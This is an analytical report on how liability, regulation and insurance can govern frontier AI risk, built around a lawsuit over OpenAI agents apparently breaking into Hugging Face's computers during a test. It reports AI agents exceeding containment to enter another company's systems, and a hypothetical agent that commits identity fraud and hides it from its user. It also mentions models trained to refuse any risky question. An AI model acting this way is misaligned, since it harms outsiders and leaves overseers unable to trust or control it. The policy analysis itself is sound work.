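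Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small field's equivalent of an environmental campaign group, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on September 29. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and is suing under the state's unfair competition law. It says it was injured because it had to divert staff and money to inform regulators and the public about the attack. California's highest court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, so the claim is not hopeless. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

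LASST asks for an injunction and no damages, so its lawyers can't be paid a share of an award. Gillette and Krier note that such suits are especially hard to finance, and they expect too few public interest groups to exist because people benefit from the groups' work whether or not they contribute. California's own suit in November partly filled that gap, since an attorney general can act for the public without waiting for Hugging Face.

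The law on responsibility is also unsettled. California's AB 316 bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm on its own. The main federal hacking law has no such provision. LawAI thinks prosecutors could plausibly apply the federal law to the break-in, but they would have to persuade a court to resolve hard questions about intent, because it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter another company's computers.

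Agencies also had trouble learning about the attack. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report losing control of a model only if someone died or suffered bodily injury. The European rules cover serious harm to property, which may mean only physical property, although the European Commission reads them to include serious cybersecurity breaches. An agency that relied on these reporting duties alone might never have heard of the break-in. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but everyone else learned whom they could sue from OpenAI's announcement.

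The court's task is fairly simple if it only has to decide whether OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's computers without permission. It becomes much harder if LASST wins, because the group also wants changes to what it considers unsafe development practices. European law requires frontier developers to test their models against attack and misuse, and the accompanying code of practice calls for results that reflect a model's full abilities. An order to keep every safeguard on during tests could therefore leave developers and regulators knowing less about what a model can do. The judge could let OpenAI switch the safeguards off if it isolates the test from the internet. But OpenAI had tried to isolate the July test, so the judge would have to decide how much isolation is enough.

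## When the threat of damages makes developers careful

OpenAI could decide how well to isolate its July test without waiting for a court ruling. Developers choose their precautions long before anyone sues, based partly on what they expect to pay if those precautions fail. Economists have a fairly exact account of when expected damages lead to enough care and when a government does better to set rules in advance. Much of that account goes back to two papers that Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School wrote in 1983.

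### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984) compares liability with safety regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought societies had mostly chosen sensibly by these tests, leaving typical accidents to liability and directly limiting many hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI has some features of both typical accidents and these hazards.

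Developers know their own models better than any official does, because they hold the test results and employ most of the leading experts. Weil argues that this gap in expertise strengthens the case for liability, since a company that expects to pay for harm can use what it knows to pick the right precautions. But a company can know more than the government and still know very little about how likely its model is to escape control. It may also be too optimistic. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes frontier AI as a young industry prone to overconfidence, with many start-ups funded by venture capital. Overconfident founders will underestimate the chance of harm, so they will take too little care even if they would have to pay for all of it.

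Any large developer could pay damages for a death that followed bad medical advice, but none could pay for an epidemic that its model helped someone start. The test of ability to pay is therefore met for the first danger but not the second, and this test matters more than the others.

Whether anyone sues depends a good deal on how the company releases its model. If users reach the model through the company's servers, the company can keep a record of what they did. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a private copy. Ramakrishnan points out that the victims of a cyberattack may then be unable to show which model the attacker used, so harm from the riskier kind of release can also be harder to trace. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) found in *Catastrophic Liability* that many developers also disclose too little about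 their safety measures and testing for outsiders to establish who should be liable.

Claimants may also struggle to find an expert witness. Former employees of the AI companies founded many of the leading independent groups that test frontier models. Ramakrishnan suspects that many of these specialists still own shares in their old employers, and their groups need the companies' permission to examine new models.

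The cost of running each system is the easiest test to apply. Lawsuits cost nothing until somebody is hurt, while an agency has to pay its inspectors every year. This strongly favors liability where millions of people do something slightly dangerous, but only a few companies build frontier models. If a life is valued at $10 million, an agency that cost $200 million a year, including companies' compliance costs, would pay for itself by preventing 20 deaths a year.

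### Why the two methods work better together

Shavell's other paper turns three of these considerations into a model and leaves out running costs. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell supposes that a firm spends x on care and that the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm h, the expected cost to society is

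x + p(x) × h.

A firm that faces only liability minimises something else:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

Here q is the chance that victims sue, y is the value of the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y, since a firm can't pay more than it has. If victims sometimes fail to sue, or if the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm spends too little on care.

A regulator can order the firm to spend more. But Shavell's regulator doesn't know how much harm each firm could do, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits the average firm, so safer firms spend too much and more dangerous ones spend too little.

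Two hypothetical firms can both pay damages in full. An accident would do $100 million of harm at the small firm and $4.9 billion at the large one. Each firm's chance of an accident is 1 / (1 + x), where x is its spending on care in millions of dollars. Victims sue only a quarter of the time. The last column shows the two firms' combined spending on care plus expected harm.

| Rule | Small firm's care | Large firm's care | Total cost |
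|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $9 million | $69 million | $158 million |
| Liability alone | $4 million | $34 million | $198 million |
| Best single standard alone | $49 million | $49 million | $198 million |
| Standard of $9 million plus liability | $9 million | $34 million | $193 million |

Liability and regulation do equally badly on their own, but they work better together. The modest standard stops the small firm from taking too little care, and the fear of lawsuits makes the large firm spend far more than the standard requires. Shavell proves that combining the two is usually better when the threat of damages is imperfect but still fairly strong. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would otherwise need.

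The advantage disappears if the threat becomes too weak. If victims sue only 16% of the time, liability alone costs $230 million, and adding the $9 million standard reduces that only to $221 million. The regulator should then go back to the $49 million standard, which still costs $198 million. Neither firm will do more than this standard requires, so lawsuits add nothing. But if victims always sue and firms can always pay, liability alone produces the ideal result and no standard is needed.

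For frontier AI, this supports using both methods for the ordinary injuries that reach court, and relying mostly on regulation for catastrophes. In an extension of the model that covers overconfident founders, a regulator that knows about a danger companies underestimate can raise the standard to compensate. The model assumes a competent regulator, though, and badly designed combinations can do damage. In *Restraining ChatGPT*, a 2023 study of proposed European rules, Sarel warns that companies may take excessive precautions if breaking a regulation also exposes them to lawsuits.

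### A company that cannot pay

Suppose a developer has $50 billion, and its next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The company could halve that chance by spending $100 million on better containment. It and society would save very different amounts:

Society: 0.0005 × $1 trillion = $500 million

The company: 0.0005 × $50 billion = $25 million

The benefit of containment to society is five times its cost, but the benefit to the company is only a quarter of its cost. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it couldn't pay the full damages it might owe and so isn't fully deterred by them. The name is a little misleading, because the company could still lose everything it has. But it would lose the same $50 billion whether the harm came to $100 billion or $1 trillion, so the larger harm gives it no extra reason to be careful.

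The company would need $200 billion at stake before the containment paid for itself. Several technology companies are worth far more than that. But a company's shares would probably be worth much less after it caused a trillion-dollar disaster, just when the victims needed the money. The prospect of a government rescue would reduce the stake further.

Ramakrishnan describes a worse possibility, in which the company has already caused one disaster and expects to pay $45 billion for it in a few years. It has only $5 billion left to lose, so the containment would save it just $2.5 million. It may even prefer to rush out a more dangerous model, because a big success might earn enough to pay the victims and stay in business, while a second disaster would cost its owners very little more.

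These sums assume a company that cares only about money. Executives may also care about their reputations or about preventing deaths, and some would buy the containment anyway. A government that relied on this would be trusting their consciences, since the law would give the company only a $25 million incentive to buy it.

### The case for negligence

The threat of damages can also be too strong, as it is for the invented medical service. Under strict liability, its maker would owe $1 billion a year, $400 million more than it earns, and would probably withdraw a product with a net benefit of $9 billion. Under negligence, a careful maker would owe nothing and would keep offering the service.

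An English judge wrote in 1880 that the owner of a dangerous machine ought to stop using it if it cannot earn enough to pay for the damage it does. Applying that rule to the medical service would be a mistake, because the maker collects only $60 of the roughly $1,000 that the average user gains. Ramakrishnan's main argument for a negligence rule rests on this gap. Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, even though other people receive most of the benefit. He thinks the gap is especially wide for general-purpose models, and notes that the cost of liability has probably driven some vaccines from the market.

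The maker could raise its price to $100 a year. That would cover the damages owed to bereaved families, and each user would still gain far more than they paid. Users would effectively be buying life insurance along with their medical advice. So strict liability ends the service only if users won't pay the extra $40, perhaps because they don't realise how much the advice is worth or because an overseas rival charges nothing. Some users might also be able to buy the same insurance for less elsewhere. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability can leave the people it protects worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth.

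Weil and Shavell have both proposed subsidies as another way to close the gap. A grant of $400 million a year would keep the medical service in business under strict liability. Ramakrishnan objects that a grant to the company as a whole doesn't affect how its model treats a particular question. The company would keep the grant and still save on damages by training the model to refuse any question whose answer might lead to a death. To prevent this, the government would have to subsidise particular answers in particular situations, and it is hard to imagine an agency doing that well.

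Other people's misuse raises the same difficulty. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. Almost nobody would want that result, and fear of it would lead developers to build models that teach programming badly.

### The case for strict liability

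One reason for strict liability is Weil's objection that courts ask only about familiar precautions, not about the decision to build a dangerous system. Another is that strangers, unlike customers, can't punish a harmful product by buying from someone else. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides that the easiest way is to steal people's identities with fraudulent emails. It hides what it has done, so even a careful user would never find out. The victims can't blame the user, and may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken.

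Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for this situation. Victims would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay damages. The bill wouldn't apply to the honest programming teacher, because teaching someone to program isn't a tort.

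It also wouldn't settle what to do about the medical service, where the argument for strict liability is much weaker because the victims are users and a good doctor might make the same mistakes. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, want different rules for different uses and harms, which seems sensible. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would choose the rule based on what kind of risk remains after the company has been careful, who can reduce it, and who can insure it. An AI financial adviser is a poor fit for strict liability by these criteria, because a market crash hits all its clients at once and no company can prevent or insure against it.

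Strict liability also requires a definition of malfunction, and a poor one can punish companies for trying to make their products safe. Developers usually write safety goals as absolute instructions, such as "filter harmful content". Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that this can lead to what he calls a perfection tax, because every failure of such a filter departs from the developer's stated intention and so counts as a malfunction, however good the filter is.

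A narrower version of strict liability covers only exceptional dangers. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite, which is already subject to strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a campaign group's model bill, would apply strict liability to catastrophes. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could tell which models are exceptionally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is plainly dangerous, but one that can find flaws in complicated software may help the grid's defenders more than its attackers. To classify the second model, a judge would have to weigh its risks against its benefits, much as in a negligence case.

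### Which rule works better near bankruptcy

The Future of Life Institute's bill has a further problem because it concerns harm that would exceed what a developer could pay. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives in this situation, because a company may be able to survive a catastrophe by proving that it was careful. Under strict liability, the catastrophe would ruin the company however careful it had been, so the company gains little by making one less likely or less severe.

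He illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion and could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programmes, costing $10 million, $50 million and $200 million. Without any of them, the chance of catastrophe is 2%. The table shows each programme's cost added to the damages the company can expect to pay, or to the harm society can expect to suffer.

| Programme | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Cost to company if liable | Cost to company if not liable |
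|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $0 |
| Basic | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability the company is always liable, and the basic programme is cheapest. Now suppose the rule is negligence and a court would accept nothing less than the advanced programme as reasonable care. The company will pay $50 million for the advanced programme and escape liability, because the basic programme would cost $60 million including damages. That choice halves the risk, as Ramakrishnan predicts.

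Neither rule will make the company buy the comprehensive programme, although it is the best one for society. With no precautions at all, the company expects to lose only $100 million, so it will never spend $200 million to avoid liability. A demanding court makes things worse. The advanced programme is negligent under the Hand test, because upgrading to the comprehensive one costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. If the court rules that way, the advanced programme no longer protects the company from liability, and the company will go back to the basic one. Negligence therefore helps in this example only if judges accept less care than the formula requires. A regulator could instead make the comprehensive programme a condition of releasing the model.

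### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan warns that companies may avoid tests whose results could reach a hostile lawyer. This warning applies to both rules and is his strongest argument against relying on lawsuits. Evidence that a model can cause harm helps claimants prove causation, and evidence that the company knew can lead to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a defendant's conduct was outrageous or reckless. Ramakrishnan finds this reluctance to test especially disturbing for frontier AI because society depends on the developers themselves to discover the technology's least understood risks.

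A simple example shows when the argument works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a flaw that will cause $1 billion of harm. A $5 million test would reveal it. Without the test, victims have only a 20% chance of proving their case, so the company expects to pay 10% × 20% × $1 billion = $20 million.

If engineers can repair the flaw for $20 million, the company should run the test. On average, it will spend $7 million on the test and any repair, and avoid $20 million in damages. Claimants won't be able to use the test results against it, because the repair prevents the harm.

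But suppose nobody knows how to repair the flaw, and the model is so profitable that the company would release it anyway. The test results would raise the victims' chance of winning to, say, 80%. The company would then expect to pay $80 million in damages and $5 million for the test, compared with $20 million in damages without the test, so skipping the test saves it $65 million.

Liability can therefore encourage research into problems that companies can fix and discourage research into those they can't. This is unfortunate for AI, because other people could use knowledge about the problems companies can't fix. Outside scientists might find a fix, hospitals might decide not to use the model, and a legislature might forbid its release.

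Economic theory supports both halves of the example. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) report Shavell's 1992 result that strict liability gives firms a reason to learn about risks if they can get conclusive evidence at a fixed cost. Their own model, which concerns products that firms can't easily modify, such as asbestos, shows that regulators, like courts, can make firms reluctant to investigate harm. In the model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harm, so more investigation makes the product less likely to succeed. The regulator can investigate only after the product is on sale.

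Figueroa and colleagues found that the fines and bans that would make the regulator act efficiently also remove the firm's reason to investigate. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator leaves the product on sale until someone proves it harmful, and a firm that supplies the proof is fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless the firm reveals how harmful it is. But the fine would then take all the firm's profit, so the firm gains nothing from getting the ban lifted. To get the firm to investigate, lawmakers would have to accept some bad decisions by the regulator, for instance by capping the fines for very harmful products.

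This problem can also arise outside lawsuits, whenever a company's punishment depends on what people learn after a release. An agency largely avoids it by requiring tests before release and sending its own staff to watch them.

The record of the AI companies is mixed. OpenAI has used its safety tests of GPT-4o as a defence in the Raine case, so a test can be useful to a company if its model passes. OpenAI also announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, although by then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and would have kept looking for the culprit. But what happened to Meta after its researchers wrote that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies may make company lawyers wary of such research. Nobody has measured how many studies AI companies have declined to run, and doing so would be hard because a company that avoids creating evidence is unlikely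 to record the studies it turns down.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make companies pay extra damages if they failed to look for a harm, failed to disclose it, or didn't hire independent investigators. In the example, ignorance would stay cheaper for the company until it owed $4.25 billion for every $1 billion of harm it had failed to investigate. He also suggests making directors personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe without having hired such investigators. He doubts that any of this would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and must let independent people check that they do.

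### Punitive damages for near-catastrophes

In an interview with AXRP, Weil proposed a more ambitious change to tort law, which would let people sue AI companies over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". Courts can't collect damages after human extinction, or more than a company owns after a trillion-dollar disaster, so they would collect them after a smaller accident with the same cause and could set them high enough to cover the risk the company took.

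For example, the developer with $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. It could never pay $950 billion of that, which amounts to an expected loss of $950 million. Suppose the same weakness in the model has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a warning accident that does $100 million of damage. If the court adds $47.5 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer's expected punitive damages are 1/50 × $47.5 billion = $950 million, which equals the expected loss it could not pay.

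Better containment that halves both risks now saves the company $475 million in punitive damages, on top of the $25 million it saved before. The total of $500 million equals the benefit to society, and the company will spend $100 million to save that much.

The proposal is ingenious, but in this example it works only if warning accidents are at least 19 times as common as catastrophes. If the chance of a warning accident were 1 in 100, the punitive damages would have to be $95 billion, and the company couldn't pay those either. The proposal also fails if the first accident is the catastrophe, because the court would have had no earlier accident for which to award punitive damages.

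An award of $47.5 billion would also be 475 times the damage done. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for reckless conduct, but Weil's would apply to a company that had merely taken a large risk.

Finally, the court has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If jurors think it was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award falls to $4.75 billion. These punitive damages therefore depend on a probability that experts disagree about. Weil argues that liability works despite disagreement about AI's risks, because damages follow the injuries that actually occur. That is true of ordinary compensation but not of these punitive damages. A court would at least have evidence from one accident, which a regulator acting earlier would lack.

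### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to buy insurance. The company with $50 billion would need about $150 billion of cover to have $200 billion at stake, the point at which containment pays for itself. At a 1 in 1,000 risk, the insurer should charge at least $150 million, its expected payout. If the company improves its containment, the fair premium falls by $75 million and the company's own expected losses fall by $25 million, which together just cover the cost of the improvement.

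The calculation assumes that the insurer notices the improvement and lowers the premium. If the premium stays the same, the company saves only its original $25 million. If the policy also protects the company's own $50 billion, the company saves nothing and has less reason to be careful than before. Insurers call this moral hazard. To limit it, they can inspect the company, refuse to cover it unless it follows a safety code, make it bear part of each loss, and reject claims if it broke the terms.

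Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, collected cases in which insurers had succeeded or failed at reducing harm. Some had audited their customers, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter regulation. Others had charged too little to win business, or had encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout concludes that insurance can reduce harm most where accidents are catastrophic and hurt people other than the insurers' customers, because the market does little to prevent such accidents and people are worst at judging their risk.

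A general requirement to buy insurance would not achieve this. Companies could satisfy it with ordinary policies, which typically exclude catastrophes, or with a captive, an insurer that the company owns. A captive adds no outside money and no independent inspector. Trout instead recommends a narrow requirement that covers catastrophic risks and rules out pure captives. One specialised insurer would cover the few major developers and ideally be owned jointly by them. Without competitors, it would not need to cut prices to win customers. Because the developers would share the losses, each would have a reason to worry about the others' carelessness.

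Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless governments require it. The insurer would also be regulating the industry that owned it, so the capture that Gillette and Krier feared in agencies could easily happen here. And somebody would still have to find $150 billion for a single company's policy, because an insurer that couldn't pay would be as judgment-proof as the company it covered.

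Trout also finds that insurance works best with strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, or with liability that falls on a single party. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's point about bankruptcy. Negligence has an advantage when a bankrupt company has nothing more to lose. But a company with enough properly priced insurance pays a higher premium every year if it takes more risk, so strict liability gives it a continuing reason to reduce the danger.

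### Safety research that only prevents catastrophes

Punitive damages and insurance both make risk more expensive for developers. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, the economists Chen and Hua use a mathematical model to show that punitive damages can fail even if courts set them perfectly. They study products such as self-driving cars, in which either the AI or its human user can make a mistake that injures a third party. The AI can also cause harm so large that full liability is impractical. The company decides how much the product does without human help and how much to spend on making it safer.

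In the version that The Economic Journal published in 2026, Chen and Hua found that making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can benefit society. It discourages companies from giving the AI too much autonomy, and this benefit can outweigh a reduction in their research. If the research is "balanced", so that it lowers the AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both autonomy and research. But when research targets only the extreme risk, liability can't achieve full efficiency, and regulation that limits that risk can do better.

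In the example of the warning accident, suppose the developer could spend its $100 million on a safeguard that only stops the model from helping to design a biological weapon. The safeguard halves the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, but the model makes as many ordinary mistakes as before, so warning accidents remain just as likely. The company's expected punitive damages therefore stay at $950 million. The safeguard would save the company $25 million, the same as without Weil's reform. That is less than the safeguard's cost, so the company leaves it out.

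The proposal therefore works for dangers that cause smaller accidents first. An agent that sometimes breaks into other companies' servers during tests may be such a danger, since the same containment would prevent both these break-ins and a disaster. Help with a biological weapon probably isn't, because a model could answer millions of questions harmlessly before it gives an answer that helps someone build one. An insurer could lower the premium for a developer with safeguards against this, if it understood the danger well enough to price it. A regulator would also have to understand the danger, but it could require the safeguards without working out what a trillion-dollar policy should cost.

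## How each method handles a new technology

A regulator would have to judge how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon before requiring safeguards against it, with no record of past cases to consult. A car insurer, by contrast, can look up how many drivers of each age crashed last year. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for odds that people can measure, like the insurer's, and "uncertainty" for odds they can't. Gillette and Krier mention this distinction but set it aside, following what they call current practice. They multiply harms by probabilities whether the probabilities come from records or from somebody's judgement.

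Relying on a guess does little harm for the hypothetical medical service, because its maker can study what happens to 10 million users and replace the guess with an estimate within a year or two. It matters more for a catastrophe that has never happened. Jones's estimates of how much to spend on preventing extinction depend on such guesses, and so would an analysis of almost any rule meant to prevent an AI disaster.

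### Losses without a limit

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that very unlikely extreme outcomes can dominate an expected loss. Whether they do depends on how fast the probability falls as the loss grows.

| Loss | Chance, slow fall | Adds to expected loss | Chance, fast fall | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 | $100 million | 1 in 10 | $100 million |
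| $10 billion | 1 in 100 | $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 1 in 100,000 | $1 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 1 in 10 million | $100,000 |

With the fast fall, the total stays near $111 million no matter how many rows the analyst adds. With the slow fall, every new row adds $100 million, so the total depends on where the analyst stops. Statisticians call the slow fall a fat tail.

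Weitzman argued that people with little data should expect fat tails. If they knew how widely outcomes vary, they could use a bell curve, which makes extremes vanishingly rare. But they have to estimate the spread from a few observations, and allowing for errors in that estimate makes extremes much more likely. Weitzman combined this with a standard formula for well-being. Let y be the change in the logarithm of consumption. An extra unit of consumption is then worth

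e^(−ηy),

where η reflects how much more a poor person values the extra unit than a rich one does. In a disaster y is a large negative number. As disasters get worse, this value grows exponentially, while their probability shrinks only as a power of y. The exponential wins, and the expected value is infinite. Taken literally, people today should give up almost everything they own to guarantee their descendants slightly more in the worst case.

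The economist William Nordhaus objected that the result holds only under special conditions, including that well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If losses have an upper limit, the total is finite. US agencies in effect assume such a limit when they value a life at about $10 million, which makes the deaths of all 340 million Americans a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. But the total still depends heavily on the probability of that loss. A one in a million chance adds $3.4 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance adds $340 billion, and nobody has the data to say which is closer to the truth.

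There is also more than one possible catastrophe. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that a society facing several cannot judge each separately, because paying to prevent one leaves less for the others. It may be right not to prevent some of them, even if preventing any one would be worthwhile on its own. Caution can also have a fat tail of bad outcomes, since a delayed AI system might have stopped a pandemic. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological development can reduce total risk over time if standing still is dangerous too. Weitzman's result is a good reason to examine the worst cases closely, but it can't determine how much a government should spend on any one of them.

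Some choices don't depend on the disputed probability. Gan asks whether an AI lab that needs more computing power for safety research should take it from customers or from research on more capable models. Cutting research gives safety work more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the research will eventually free. In Gan's main scenario, the lab should cut research if customers would end up with less than 63.5% of its computing power once that research is finished, and should otherwise cut service to customers. The threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% or 75%. People who disagree about the danger could therefore agree on where to take the computing power from, though probably not on how large the safety programme should be.

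### The value of waiting

An analyst who can't measure a danger today may be able to measure it later. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how long an economy should wait before adopting a powerful technology that might be disastrous. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster comes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some of them can't switch back.

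A sector should switch when

gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck.

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% belief in a disaster that would take 20 years to arrive on average, and assume that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. The product μλη is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005, so a sector should wait until a year's gain exceeds 0.5% of the possible loss. If no disaster occurs, their formula lowers the 20% belief to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

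In the model's example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, no sector should adopt it for about 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If it adds 1.8 points, adoption should start after about nine years but take almost 60 to finish. Full adoption takes longer in the second case because, in this model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and the loss from a short delay is small compared with very large future gains.

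Private firms would adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, with some of the most dangerous uses coming first because they are profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for social media platforms. A single tax on all users would slow adoption without correcting the order. A government could correct the order by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, while leaving other sectors free to use it.

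Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. The most important one for AI is that people learn about the danger as time passes, however few of them use the technology. Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If people discover harms by using AI, faster adoption reveals them sooner, which generally favours adopting AI quickly, especially if people can later stop using it. Each assumption holds for some dangers. Researchers can study whether a model lies to its developers before any customer has it, but they could hardly have learned how chatbots affect lonely teenagers if no teenager had used one.

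*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows both the regulator and the developer to learn about a technology as it is scaled up. The regulator caps how far the developer may scale up in each period and adjusts how fast the cap rises as evidence comes in. A developer that privately discovers a danger can go slower than the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee. Society does at least as well as if the regulator had chosen the pace, whatever the developer learns and however much it undervalues harm to others. The result gives some support to Amodei's idea of limiting the rate of progress, but it assumes that the regulator can measure how far the technology has advanced and enforce the cap, which would be difficult inside an AI lab.

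### Testing on a few users first

Under a simpler, two-stage policy, the developer tests a model on a limited group, and the regulator then decides whether to allow its release to everyone. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show why this can work when the developer and the regulator disagree about the danger.

Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits a year if everyone used it, but may have a flaw that would do $100 billion of harm a year. The regulator puts the chance of the flaw at 20% and the developer puts it at 1%. Either a full release or a test on 1% of users would reveal the flaw within a year, after which the developer would withdraw the model. The table shows the expected benefit minus harm over two years.

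| Choice | Regulator's estimate | Developer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | −$2 billion | $18.9 billion |
| Test on 1% of users, then decide | $7.9 billion | $10 billion |
| Never release | $0 | $0 |

Guerreiro and colleagues find that damages fail when a developer is too optimistic, because such a developer wants to release the model at once even if it would receive all of the benefits and pay for all of the harm. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, but the right tax depends on what the developer privately believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because the regulator can set it without knowing the developer's beliefs.

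The regulator does have to rely on its own estimate of the chance of a flaw, but the estimate needn't be precise. In this example, testing is the best choice for anyone who puts that chance between 10% and 91%, so officials who put it at 15% and officials who put it at 60% would both order testing. An expert who put it at 5% would still prefer an immediate release.

Developers sometimes run limited tests voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026 that was meant to produce information about its risks. In their economic model, though, an unregulated developer tests on too many people or skips the test, because it ignores most of the harm to outsiders.

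The second stage is useful only if the regulator can still withdraw the model. If a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. For an irreversible release, Guerreiro and colleagues instead use a single decision to allow or forbid it, and the regulator's estimate of the odds matters much more. The test must also be able to reveal the danger. If only one person in 10 million would use a model to build a weapon, a test on 100,000 people has a 1% chance of including that person. For such a danger, having specialists try to misuse the model would probably reveal more than testing it on ordinary users. A test can also cause harm, as Hugging Face found in July.

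### How good the forecasts have been

Every method described so far needs some forecast of what AI will be able to do. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd's own forecasts were also wrong.

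| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
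| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent to a survey expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. But the same respondents' forecasts were about 13 points too low on a test of using a computer and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. The hacking forecast would have been especially important to a regulator.

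These are mostly forecasts of ability, and ability is only one input to a welfare analysis. A model that proves theorems decades early isn't necessarily more likely to hurt anyone. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So the record is little help in judging whether Jones's 1% risk of extinction is too high or too low. But it suggests that dangers that depend on ability, such as skilled hacking, may arrive sooner than an agency's baseline assumes. A rule that takes two years to write should probably apply when a model passes some test of ability, rather than on a date officials chose from a forecast.

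Company leaders made the best forecasts. Todd found that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. An agency could use that as a rule of thumb, but it would then rely on forecasts from the companies it regulates, which is close to the capture that Gillette and Krier describe.

### Suing over something new

Courts can apply existing law to a new technology without forecasting the harm it will do. If a company released a new kind of AI agent tomorrow and it emptied a stranger's bank account, the stranger could sue before anyone had passed a statute on agents, defined the term or estimated how often such losses occur.

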